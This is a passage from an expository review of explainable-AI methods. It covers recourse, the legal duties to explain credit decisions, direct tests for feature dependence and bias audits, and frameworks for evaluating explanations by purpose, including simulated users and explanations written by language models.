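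De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, show that the advice can fail even if the model stays the same. In simulations, they kept the classifier fixed and let people's circumstances follow a trend, as incomes do under inflation. Recommendations became less reliable as the trend grew stronger, including those from methods designed to tolerate uncertainty about a person's data. They propose an algorithm that plans for when the person will complete the change. It did better in the simulations, but it needs a forecast of how the population will develop.

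The advice can also stop working when many people follow it. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers applicants who compete for a limited number of places. If many of them make the recommended changes and reapply, the threshold rises, and some are rejected again after spending time and money.

### Why similar people may get different advice

Many researchers want explanations to be robust, so that a tiny change in a person's data does not cause a large change in the explanation. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that robustness conflicts with recourse. Their theorem covers every attribution method, as well as counterfactual explanations, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerned what readers can infer from complete and linear methods.

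Fokkema and colleagues require only that an explanation point in a direction in which the person can improve sufficiently by moving no further than a distance δ. If no such direction exists, the explanation may be anything. They prove that for any measure of improvement that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method can both meet this requirement at every input and vary continuously.

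Even for a model as simple as f(x) = x², an explanation that varies continuously with x cannot tell everyone which way to move. Suppose everyone wants to raise their output by at least 1 and can move x by up to 2. Moving right works exactly when x ≥ −3/4, and moving left works exactly when x ≤ 3/4. The explanation therefore has to be negative below −3/4, meaning "move left", and positive above 3/4, meaning "move right". Because it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would reach the goal.

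The conflict arises wherever the best direction switches from one side to the other, so it is likely to affect most models with curved or irregular boundaries. It does not arise for a linear classifier, or for any other model whose approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that any point between two approved inputs is also approved. In these cases, each refused person has exactly one nearest approved input, which moves smoothly as the person's data change.

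This limit is less troubling for a refused applicant than it sounds, because two nearly identical people may receive different advice and both can still get advice that works. Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse. They suggest giving people all the directions that work instead of choosing one, but this again raises the lender's worry about revealing the model.

### What the law requires

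In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders that refuse someone credit to explain why. According to Barocas and colleagues, lenders must give all the actual principal reasons in these adverse action notices. Notices usually list no more than four reasons, which can be as brief as "length of residence", with no indication of whether it was too long or too short.

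Neither the Act nor Regulation B requires importance scores, but the official commentary on the regulation suggests that a lender using a scoring system could identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In a scorecard that simply adds up points, that shortfall is the factor's interventional Shapley value. The commentary also allows the lender to compare the applicant with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Both methods identify the applicant's greatest weaknesses rather than the factors she could most easily change.

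Responsiveness scores, which Cheon and colleagues present as a replacement for SHAP in these notices, could omit a principal reason that the regulation requires, such as age or an old default, because the applicant can't change it. A lender could avoid this by listing the principal reasons separately from the changes that could help the applicant.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau has since changed course on much of its work. *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that the bureau had removed over a decade of consumer guidance and public records from its website. Taking down a page does not by itself withdraw a circular, and the circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the Act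 and Regulation B.

The bureau has also narrowed Regulation B. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing the plaintiffs, two groups sued on October 29, 2026 over the removal or weakening of three protections. The bureau's November 2025 proposal covered unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, but not the notices.

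The European Union's main data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this did not amount to a binding right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled otherwise on February 27, 2025, in a case involving the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

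The court added that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had recommended. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

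Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It does not mention importance scores. The article applies to high-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the article's start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. When people can use the right in practice therefore depends on when those rules take effect, as well as on the article's own start date.

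### How legal experts judged the explanations

A lender cannot simply pick an approved method to comply with the GDPR. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for a bank's automated credit decision, including SHAP scores and examples of similar cases with a different outcome. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six.

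The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods satisfied the GDPR. The experts judged an explanation largely by whether it would help a person exercise her rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

The study had too few participants to show what lawyers in general think, let alone what a court would decide. State and colleagues also designed it before the AI Act included a right to an explanation, so it covers only the GDPR. But the experts were concerned with contesting decisions, a need that recourse methods don't meet. A recourse method might advise a loan applicant to pay off a debt. If the bank has recorded a debt that isn't hers, she instead needs to know which data the bank used so that she can have the mistake corrected.

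## Direct tests for debugging, auditing and choosing features

A bank's developers and auditors can run its loan model on any input they like, and the developers can also retrain it, whereas a loan applicant sees only what the bank tells her. This access lets developers and auditors answer many of their questions by changing one thing, chosen to suit the question, and measuring the effect. They don't need to divide a prediction among its features to do this.

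### Does the model respond to a feature it should ignore?

Suppose a developer suspects that a model for reading X-rays responds to a watermark. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear scores can be no better than guessing at detecting this, and they analyse a test that works. The developer chooses a range δ over which to vary the feature, and the smallest response ε that would matter. She then runs the model on n random values from that range, keeping everything else unchanged. If any output changes, the model depends on the feature.

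The test never gives a false alarm, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time. It can miss a real response if every draw lands where the output happens not to move. To limit that risk, the developer has to assume that the output changes no faster than some rate L. A response of size ε then can't be a thin spike. It has to spread over a stretch of values 2ε/L wide, so the chance that at least one of n draws lands in it is

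1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 5% and a response of 1%, each draw has a 40% chance of finding the response, and five draws have a 92% chance.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when features vary together, because each draw has to fall in the right range for all of them. For ten pixels, the chance per draw is 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting a response over 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs. By the same formula, twenty pixels would take about 210 million.

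Even these figures look optimistic, because the proof does not cover responses that peak at the edge of the range, where half of the stretch falls outside it. In the worst case, ten pixels would then need about 22 million random draws. The developer can avoid this problem by testing fixed changes of 0.9%, 2.7% and 4.5%, which together detect any response of 1%. Three runs are enough for one feature, and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs cover every combination for ten pixels.

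She can often avoid the explosion by narrowing the question. If she only wants to know whether the watermark matters, she can erase it from some X-rays, paste it onto others, and compare the outputs with and without it, which takes two runs per image. This test won't reveal a response to some odd change in three pixels, but she isn't looking for one.

The guarantee covers only one input and one range of values, and it depends on knowing L. A decision tree's output can jump at a threshold, so no value of L is large enough, and any finite set of queries can miss a narrow jump.

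Bilodeau and colleagues used a similar procedure to determine the correct answers in the experiments described earlier. They ran each network on 20 evenly spaced values of a feature, up to 10% of its range on either side of its original value, and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the results. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. A direct test would have scored perfectly because it supplied the correct answers, so the experiments are no evidence of its accuracy. They do show that testing single features takes little computation. Each feature needed 20 runs, compared with up to 50,000 for one row of SHAP scores (500 subsets of features, each filled in from 100 background cases).

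### Would accuracy fall without this feature?

A developer who wants to drop a column, perhaps because it is expensive to collect, can't find out by querying the current model. That model may rely on the column heavily, while a new one could get the same information elsewhere. She has to train a second model without the column and compare the two on data that neither has seen. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define the score of feature j as

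LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

Here Y is the outcome, μ is the best prediction from all the features, and μ₋ⱼ is the best prediction without feature j. The score is the rise in squared error from leaving out feature j, and dividing it by the variance of Y gives the fall in R².

If the worth of a set of features is how well they predict the outcome, a Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller models one could build, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) also explains. LOCO uses only the score for the full model. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why the smaller models should matter, since most predict badly. They also say that a LOCO score of 7.2 means dropping the feature would increase the error by 7.2, while a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning. LOCO needs only one extra model per feature. Accurate Shapley values may require thousands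 of models, because the number of smaller models to sample grows with the size of the data set.

*Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) objects that LOCO scores aren't complete when features are correlated. They don't add up to the total, just as crediting each feature with what the score would lose without it gave 45 points instead of 35 in the first loan example. Somebody deciding about one column doesn't need the scores to add up, but dropping several columns at once is risky. If B and C are copies of each other, each has a LOCO score of zero, yet dropping both could ruin the model. It's safer to drop one and recalculate, or to score groups of features. For groups, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the feature of interest, repeatedly adding the remaining feature most correlated with it, and recording the loss at each step.

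A zero therefore means that the other features can replace this one, but people may misread it as meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on this feature. In a linear model, the LOCO score is the squared coefficient times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. Verdinelli and Wasserman regard the second factor as a distortion and recommend dividing by it, which leaves the squared coefficient. That makes sense for a scientist who wants to know how strongly the outcome depends on the feature. The developer with the expensive column should use the undivided score, because she wants to know whether the other columns can replace the expensive one.

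Correlation affects Shapley values too, because a feature shares its credit even with irrelevant copies. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) concludes that giving credit to irrelevant features undermines the use of Shapley values for feature selection. Verdinelli and Wasserman don't recommend Shapley values for general use, but say they may help in special cases such as computer experiments, where the user controls how the features vary.

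LOCO's accuracy depends on the models used to estimate it. In one simulation by Verdinelli and Wasserman, standard random forests underestimated the normalised score, and the error grew as the features became more correlated. Fitting a linear regression first and then training the forest on its residuals largely fixed this.

### How the axioms can mislead feature selection

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, use small games to show that the axioms can work against someone choosing features. Their taxicab game gives three players scores of 1, 3 and 6. We can get these scores by supposing that three features are worth 3, 7 and 10 on their own, and that any group is worth as much as its best member. (Passengers who share a taxi along one route similarly pay the fare of whoever travels furthest.)

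Feature 1 adds 3 when it comes first, which happens in two of the six orders, and otherwise adds nothing. Feature 2 adds 7 in the two orders where it comes first, 4 in the order where it follows only feature 1, and nothing when it comes after feature 3. Feature 3 adds 10 when it comes first, 7 when it follows only feature 1, and 3 when it comes after feature 2.

| Feature | Worth on its own | Shapley value | Loss if dropped |
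|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

A model that uses only feature 3 performs as well as one that uses all three features, yet the other two get 40% of the credit. A developer who kept the top features until they accounted for 90% of the total would keep feature 2, even though it adds nothing once feature 3 is included. Feature 2's credit comes entirely from orders in which it is added before feature 3, and nobody who has feature 3 would build a model without it.

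The ranking is still right in that game, but scores like the 2, 4 and 4 in the secret-holder game of Fryer and colleagues can lead to a bad choice. Suppose two features are copies, worth 7 separately or together, and a third is worth nothing alone but adds 3 to either copy. The copies score 4 each and the third feature scores 2. Picking the two highest-scoring features gives both copies, worth 7, while one copy and the third feature would be worth 10.

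Some of the practical trouble with Shapley values comes from the quantity people choose to divide among the features. SHAP divides the model's predictions, and it ranked features badly in simulations by Fryer and colleagues. SAGE, a Shapley method that divides the model's predictive performance, did well in two of three cases. Performance is at least what someone selecting features cares about.

### Which kind of discrimination does the auditor mean?

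American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is using a protected attribute such as race (or a proxy for it) to make decisions, from disparate impact, which is a difference in outcomes between groups. An auditor has to decide which to look for before choosing a test, because a model can pass some tests and fail others.

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. Its model does not take ethnicity as an input, but it requires a higher income in area A than in area B. Area A has 150 minority applicants and 50 others, and everyone else lives in area B. Incomes have the same distribution in both areas and both groups. In either group, 30% of people earn enough to meet area A's requirement and 60% earn enough to meet area B's.

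| What the auditor wants to know | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use ethnicity itself? | Change the recorded ethnicity and rerun the model | No decision changes |
| Could the area reveal ethnicity? | Find the area with the largest minority share | 75% in area A, against 20% overall |
| Does the model use the area against people? | Move everyone in area A to area B on paper and rerun the model | 60 refusals become approvals |
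| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Compare approval rates | 37.5% for the minority, 58.1% for others |

A Shapley analysis doesn't spare the auditor this choice, because whoever picks the value function has already decided whether indirect influence counts.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, developed a version of the proxy test at the lender Upstart. It divides a feature's values into regions and finds the region with the highest share of group members. An overall correlation can miss a proxy that reveals membership for only a few people, but a flexible model can exploit even one revealing value. The feature counts as a proxy if the highest share reaches

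T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is how many times the odds of membership have to rise. Using B gives groups of different sizes the same standard. A fixed threshold of 95% would require the odds to rise 19-fold for a group that makes up half of the applicants, but about 614-fold for one that makes up 3%.

The auditor still has to choose B. The odds of belonging to the minority are 3 to 1 in area A and 1 to 4 overall, so they are 12 times as high in area A. The area counts as a proxy if B is 10 but not if B is 19. Sharma suggests calibrating B on features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between groups. That makes the standard consistent with current practice but doesn't show that the practice is fair.

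Features that look harmless individually can also reveal membership in a protected group when combined. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) tests for this by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs. In its experiments, biased training labels did the most damage on the four data sets with the strongest proxies, and made no significant difference on two with weaker ones. Both tests examine only the data, so they show what a model could do, and an auditor has to run the model to find out what it actually does.

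The method in Barach (2026), *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores a candidate, resets the protected attributes and their known proxies to the values of the advantaged group, and scores the candidate again. It flags the decision if the outcome changes. Barach reports that the size of the change in score identified such decisions with an AUROC of 0.963 on census data. But the paper also defines a biased decision as one whose outcome changes, so the AUROC is little evidence of how well the method detects discrimination.

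In the same work, Barach also tried the share of a candidate's attribution that came from protected features, but its AUROC was 0.265, worse than chance. A candidate far below the threshold can have a large share but no prospect of a different outcome, while a small contribution can decide a borderline case. A serious weakness of the reset test is that it can't detect a proxy nobody has listed. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups but didn't close it, because features Barach had classed as merit still correlated with the protected attributes.

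The usual American test for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The imaginary bank fails, since 37.5/58.1 is about 65%. An auditor who can query the model may also want to know where the gap is widest. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) compares predictions for pairs of people drawn from two groups, both overall and at particular values of a feature such as income.

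All these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. Lenders seldom record race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), using these estimates tends to shrink the measured gap even when most of them are right, and it can create gaps that aren't there.

If an audit finds a proxy, the developer can refit the model without it, as in LOCO. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), an American legal analysis, treats the result as relevant to whether an employer has a less discriminatory alternative. If the new model predicts just as well, removing the proxy reduces indirect discrimination without this loss of accuracy. If it predicts worse, the employer may argue that the information was a business necessity.

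### Why did the average prediction change?

A bank may find that an unchanged model approves more people this year than last. The applicants must have changed, and the bank wants to know which changes account for the difference. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) answers this with a Shapley value. The players are changes in the applicant population, such as in the proportion who have a job, or the proportion of those with a job who earn under $50,000. The worth of a set of changes is how much the average prediction would move if only those changes had happened.

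Suppose the model approves 20% of people without a job, 50% of employed people on low incomes and 90% of employed people on high incomes. Last year 50% of applicants had a job, and 60% of those had low incomes. This year 70% have a job, and 40% of those have low incomes.

| Order of the changes | More people employed | Fewer low incomes among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment first | +9.2 points | +5.6 points | +14.8 points |
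| Incomes first | +10.8 points | +4.0 points | +14.8 points |
| Average | +10.0 points | +4.8 points | +14.8 points |

The usual objections to Shapley values are much weaker here. The bank has a total to divide, so it wants completeness. It also doesn't have to invent a value for an absent feature, because treating a change as one that hasn't happened yet means using last year's proportion.

Bewley and colleagues still had to choose which quantities to treat as players, because the axioms don't specify them. They considered using the proportion of people in each final subgroup, such as employed people on low incomes. Those proportions have to add up to 1, so changing one means adjusting the others, and there are many ways to do it. One such adjustment gave a score of +0.017 to a subgroup whose size hadn't changed. Proportions within a subgroup can change independently, which avoids the problem.

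The method takes its subgroups from the branches of a decision tree. If the model is a single tree, these subgroups explain the whole shift. For a forest of many trees, Bewley and colleagues use the branches of one tree and add an extra player for changes in the average prediction within that tree's final subgroups. The absolute value of this player's score, as a percentage of the shift, measures how much is left unexplained. The software tries every tree in the forest and keeps the one that leaves the least unexplained. For other models, such as neural networks, it grows a new tree designed to leave little unexplained.

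The size of the unexplained part depends heavily on the choice of tree. For a forest that predicted breast cancer, it ranged from 0.4% to 31.2%. For a neural network that predicted diabetes, an ordinary tree left 73% unexplained, while the specially grown one left 8.1%. Across 250 shifts between American states and years in census data, the average unexplained part was below 6% for every type of model.

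A low unexplained percentage doesn't prove that the explanation is right. The percentage is a net figure, so a rise in one subgroup can cancel a fall in another, and picking the best of 100 trees may favour trees where this happens. Bewley and colleagues also acknowledge that a tree grown to imitate another model may credit features that the model doesn't use, and that each score depends on which other changes are in the list. But a user who sees that 40% is unexplained knows to distrust the result, and an ordinary SHAP chart gives no such warning. A Shapley value can evidently suit a specific purpose when the user's question defines the game.

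### Using a scan to decide what to test

Most of these tests check a specific suspicion, and a developer with hundreds of columns may not have one. The best argument for keeping general attribution methods is that a quick scan may point to something nobody had thought of, which a direct test can then confirm or rule out. Bewley and colleagues recommend using their own method in much the same way, calling its results a "starting point" for questions that require knowledge of the field.

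In one of their examples, a tree trained on census data predicted public health coverage for 29% of people in one sample and 35% in another. The largest contribution to the difference, 4.2 of the 6 points, came from a fall from 78% to 29% in the proportion of disabled people who lived in Alaska. Bewley and colleagues infer that the model had picked up a geographic inequality in coverage for disabled people.

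That is worth investigating, but the samples were arbitrary mixtures of states, and an auditor can't tell from the score alone whether the inequality exists or whether the model exaggerates it. To check, the auditor could change the recorded state for disabled people, rerun the model, and compare its predictions with their actual coverage.

A scan is much less reliable for ruling out a feature, because a feature the model uses can score zero on every row of the data. For single columns in a table, the developer may not need attribution scores at all. Trying 20 values of each of 100 features takes only 2,000 model runs per case, so the developer can test every feature directly. Attribution saves more work when the alternative is to retrain the model a hundred times. The shuffled-data version of SHAP proposed by Bhattacharjee and colleagues can then identify features that are safe to drop,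 so the developer has to refit the model only to test the others.

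## Choosing and testing an explanation for a stated purpose

Developers and auditors can often test a model themselves, but applicants, doctors and fraud analysts usually see only the explanation someone chose for them. To choose well, a designer has to settle in advance who the user is, what she must decide, how to measure whether the explanation helps her, and what form she can read.

### Naming the purpose

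*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives three reasons for wanting an explanation: dignity (being owed an explanation), action (learning how to get a different result) and justification (judging whether the rules are defensible). Kumar and colleagues used these three reasons in their critique.

Someone who wants to judge a model's rules may need more than an explanation of the model. Selbst and Barocas argue that an accurate description of a model does not establish whether its basis for decisions is justified. People usually accept a rule if it makes intuitive sense to them. But machine learning is often valued because it finds patterns that defy intuition, so intuition is a poor way to judge those patterns. Selbst and Barocas therefore want explanations of how developers built the model. A bank might have to explain why it used certain data or why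 it chose to predict missed payments.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers designers a framework of three questions: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. The paper sorts users into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Knowledge of the field | Technical knowledge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Researchers, engineers | Low | High | Debug and improve the model |
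| Operators | Doctors, bankers | High | Low | Use the model's output in decisions |
| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Medium | Medium | Check fairness, robustness and compliance |
| Subjects | Patients, customers | Low | Low | Understand, contest or trust a decision |

The "what" covers whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, whether to describe the model's behaviour or its internal workings, how much access to the model the method needs, and how much computing it takes. The "how" covers whether to present the explanation as numbers, pictures, text or an interactive tool.

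Dhar and colleagues try this out on a hospital model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days. The users are doctors who need support for interventions, and the hospital has little money for explanation tools. Answering the three questions leads them to a bar chart of SHAP scores. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may not understand how SHAP works, but expect good presentation to solve that. They also point out that the design leaves out the patient.

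The main problem is that SHAP scores don't show what would happen if the doctor changed the patient's treatment, and a better chart would not fix that. The designers asked for support for interventions but ended up with SHAP, the usual default. None of the three questions required them to say how they would know whether the explanation had worked.

### Writing the purpose down as a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman provide such a measure by treating the purpose as a decision problem. The designer lists the possible states of the world, the actions the user can take, and the utility of each action in each state. She also needs data on how the information the user sees relates to the true state.

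Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The patient either has the disease or does not. A biopsy that finds the disease is worth 1, a biopsy that finds nothing is worth 0, and skipping the biopsy is worth a fixed amount in between, such as 0.5. For any information V, the best average score that anyone could reach is

R(V) = E[ max over actions a of E[u(a, s) | V] ]

where u is the utility and s is the true state. This is the score of a perfect reasoner, who knows how likely the disease is given V and always picks the best action.

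Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups, and 70% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. Doctors who read the X-rays themselves order biopsies for half of all patients, and 60% of those patients have the disease.

| Information used | Best policy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall rate of 40% | No biopsies | 0.50 |
| The doctors' own decisions | Biopsy whenever the doctor would | 0.55 |
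| The X-rays | Biopsy everyone in the 70% group | 0.60 |

Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation, which in this example would be:

- The theoretic value is the score with the full inputs minus the score with no information about the individual patient, 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. It measures how much there is to gain from telling patients apart.
- The human-complementary value is the score with the full inputs minus the best score that the doctors' own decisions allow, 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05. It measures what is left to gain after the doctors have used their own judgement.
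- The behavioural value is the actual change in the doctors' average score when they get the explanation. If a randomised trial raised it from 0.55 to 0.57, the behavioural value would be 0.02, or 40% of what was left to gain.

Designers can work through these in order. If the theoretic value is tiny, no explanation will help much with this decision. If it is large but doctors already capture most of it, an expensive trial is unlikely to find a benefit. If doctors have information about a patient that isn't in the model's inputs, the benchmark should include their decisions as well as those inputs.

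The theoretic value is the same whichever explanation a designer chooses, so Guo and colleagues compare explanations by calculating how well a perfect reasoner would do with each one alone. On real hospital records and chest X-rays, the reasoner would do better with examples of similar patients than with SHAP or LIME scores. It would do far better with the records and X-rays themselves than with any of these explanations. Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match what helps people in practice.

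The results depend on the utility, which somebody has to choose. In the biopsy example, skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, so missing a disease scores the same as correctly leaving a healthy patient alone. Many hospitals would object to that, but writing the utility down at least lets them see and dispute it. If people disagree about the utility, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for many thresholds at which a user might switch actions, and reporting the lowest value. The range has to exclude extreme thresholds, because a doctor who would order a biopsy at any probability of disease gains nothing from information, and the lowest value would then always be zero.

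Of the three reasons Selbst and Barocas give for wanting an explanation, this framework best suits the wish to act on it. It requires a choice between actions and a true state that someone can eventually check. An applicant who simply feels that the bank owes her an explanation is not choosing between actions, and there is no agreed answer to whether the bank's rules are fair.

### Why a perfect reasoner gains nothing

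Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the model's inputs and its prediction is worthless to a perfect reasoner who already has both:

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

The inputs and the prediction fully determine the explanation, so someone who has already drawn every possible conclusion from a patient's records can't learn more about the patient's illness from SHAP scores derived from those records. If they have all the model's inputs, the prediction is no use to them either, for the same reason. Anyone who expects an explanation to help therefore assumes that people don't draw every conclusion they could from the information they have.

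That is a safe assumption, and Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation could help. A doctor may read the records imperfectly, and may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the disease than how hundreds of measurements do. Or she may know the probabilities but choose badly because she is short of time. She could then compare the highlighted features with her own knowledge to judge whether to accept the model's prediction. Someone with no relevant knowledge can't make that comparison and would need to be told how likely the prediction is to be right, which a list of feature scores doesn't include.

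The proof covers questions about the patient, with the model held fixed. It doesn't cover questions about the model, such as when an auditor wants to know whether it responds to a watermark. The auditor can't tell from one X-ray and one prediction, but an explanation computed by running the model on altered X-rays might contain the answer. So when the question is about the model, an explanation can give even a perfect reasoner new information.

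### Real and random highlights

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw a heatmap highlighting the words that influenced an AI model, some saw similar reviews, and some saw a heatmap highlighting words picked at random.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
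| Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

People's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. But random highlights produced a gain of seven percentage points, compared with ten for real highlights, and the two intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or makes them more willing to trust the model. Without the random heatmap, researchers would have credited the whole gain to the attribution method. The fraud trials included placebos for the same reason.

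In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted this, because the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. They did this analysis after the results were known, so predicting the results of a new experiment would be a stronger test.

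### Simulated users

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most of them compare only a few explanation methods, often the most popular ones. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose screening the candidates first with a simulated user, an algorithm that learns to do the user's task:

1. The researcher writes many questions of the kind the user would face. Each comes with the correct answer and exactly the information that a participant would see, including the explanation.
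2. She trains a machine-learning model to answer the questions from that information.
3. She tests it on new questions, then repeats the process with other explanations and compares the accuracies.

Chen and colleagues tried this on three use cases. In forward simulation, the user predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual reasoning, which they took from Kumar and colleagues, the user says whether raising a certain feature would raise the output. In the data-bug task, the user says whether the model's training data contained a systematic error. In the version tested on people, the average age, 38, had replaced the real ages of 10% of high earners.

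Chen and colleagues compared the algorithm with people in each task. They took the human results for forward simulation from an earlier study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal. For the other two tasks, they recruited 20 online workers per explanation, who practised on 15 questions with feedback and then answered 15 more. In the table, "GAM" stands for the curves of a generalized additive model, and "Anchors" is a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule.

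| Task | Information | Algorithm's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Forward simulation | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| Forward simulation | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| Counterfactual reasoning | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
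| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Data bug | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| Data bug | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Data bug | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

This is some of the best evidence for choosing explanations by purpose. LIME helped people say which way a prediction would move, but SHAP did not. When they had to find the data bug, SHAP helped and LIME made no significant difference. A general ranking of the two methods would have been wrong for one of these tasks.

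In the counterfactual task, people with SHAP scored 41%, which wasn't significantly different from the 49% for people with no explanation. So although 41% looks worse than guessing, it is weak evidence that SHAP misled people into thinking a positive SHAP score meant that raising the feature's value would raise the prediction. People who saw only predictions in the data-bug task also scored 41%, and they had no explanation to mislead them.

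Chen and colleagues intend simulated users to inform studies with people, not to replace them. If a trained algorithm can learn almost nothing useful from an explanation, there is little reason to spend money testing that explanation on people. But an algorithm's success shows only that the explanation contains useful information. When given LIME explanations, the algorithm was nearly perfect at counterfactual reasoning, while people were wrong almost a third of the time. Small differences in performance between algorithms may not carry over to people. The simulation also leaves out people's biases and the design of the display.

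Guo and colleagues add that an explanation that carries little information by itself may still be valuable because it prompts people to use what they know. A warning that the model is often wrong might lead a doctor to rely on her own examination. A simulated user has no examination to rely on, so this method would probably undervalue the warning.

### Putting scores into words

An explanation also has to be in a form its user can read. Many people would rather read a sentence than a chart, and language models can now write explanations of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared these explanations with attribution scores turned into sentences.

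Researchers gave three small language models a passage and a question about it. To explain each answer, they used an attribution method related to SHAP. This method alters parts of the passage and measures how the answer changes. They put the result into a sentence template, such as one stating that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence in the passage. They also collected the reasons the models themselves gave, either after the answer or step by step before it.

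The measure of an explanation's usefulness was how much it helped a second language model predict the first model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The second model made predictions with and without the explanation for 1,204 pairs of questions. The table shows how much each explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across the three models.

| Explanation | Gain (percentage points) |
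|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most important sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The unit of text that gets the score matters a great deal. A single word was almost useless, and naming both words and the sentence worked less well than naming the sentence alone. More fluent wording didn't help. The rewriting model had to fit the evidence into one short sentence, which may have removed useful detail.

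Step-by-step reasoning did best, but much of its benefit came from the information it gave about the passage. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict other models' answers, the gain still averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the benefit carried over to models that hadn't produced the reasoning, so most of it can't be specific to how Llama reached its answer.

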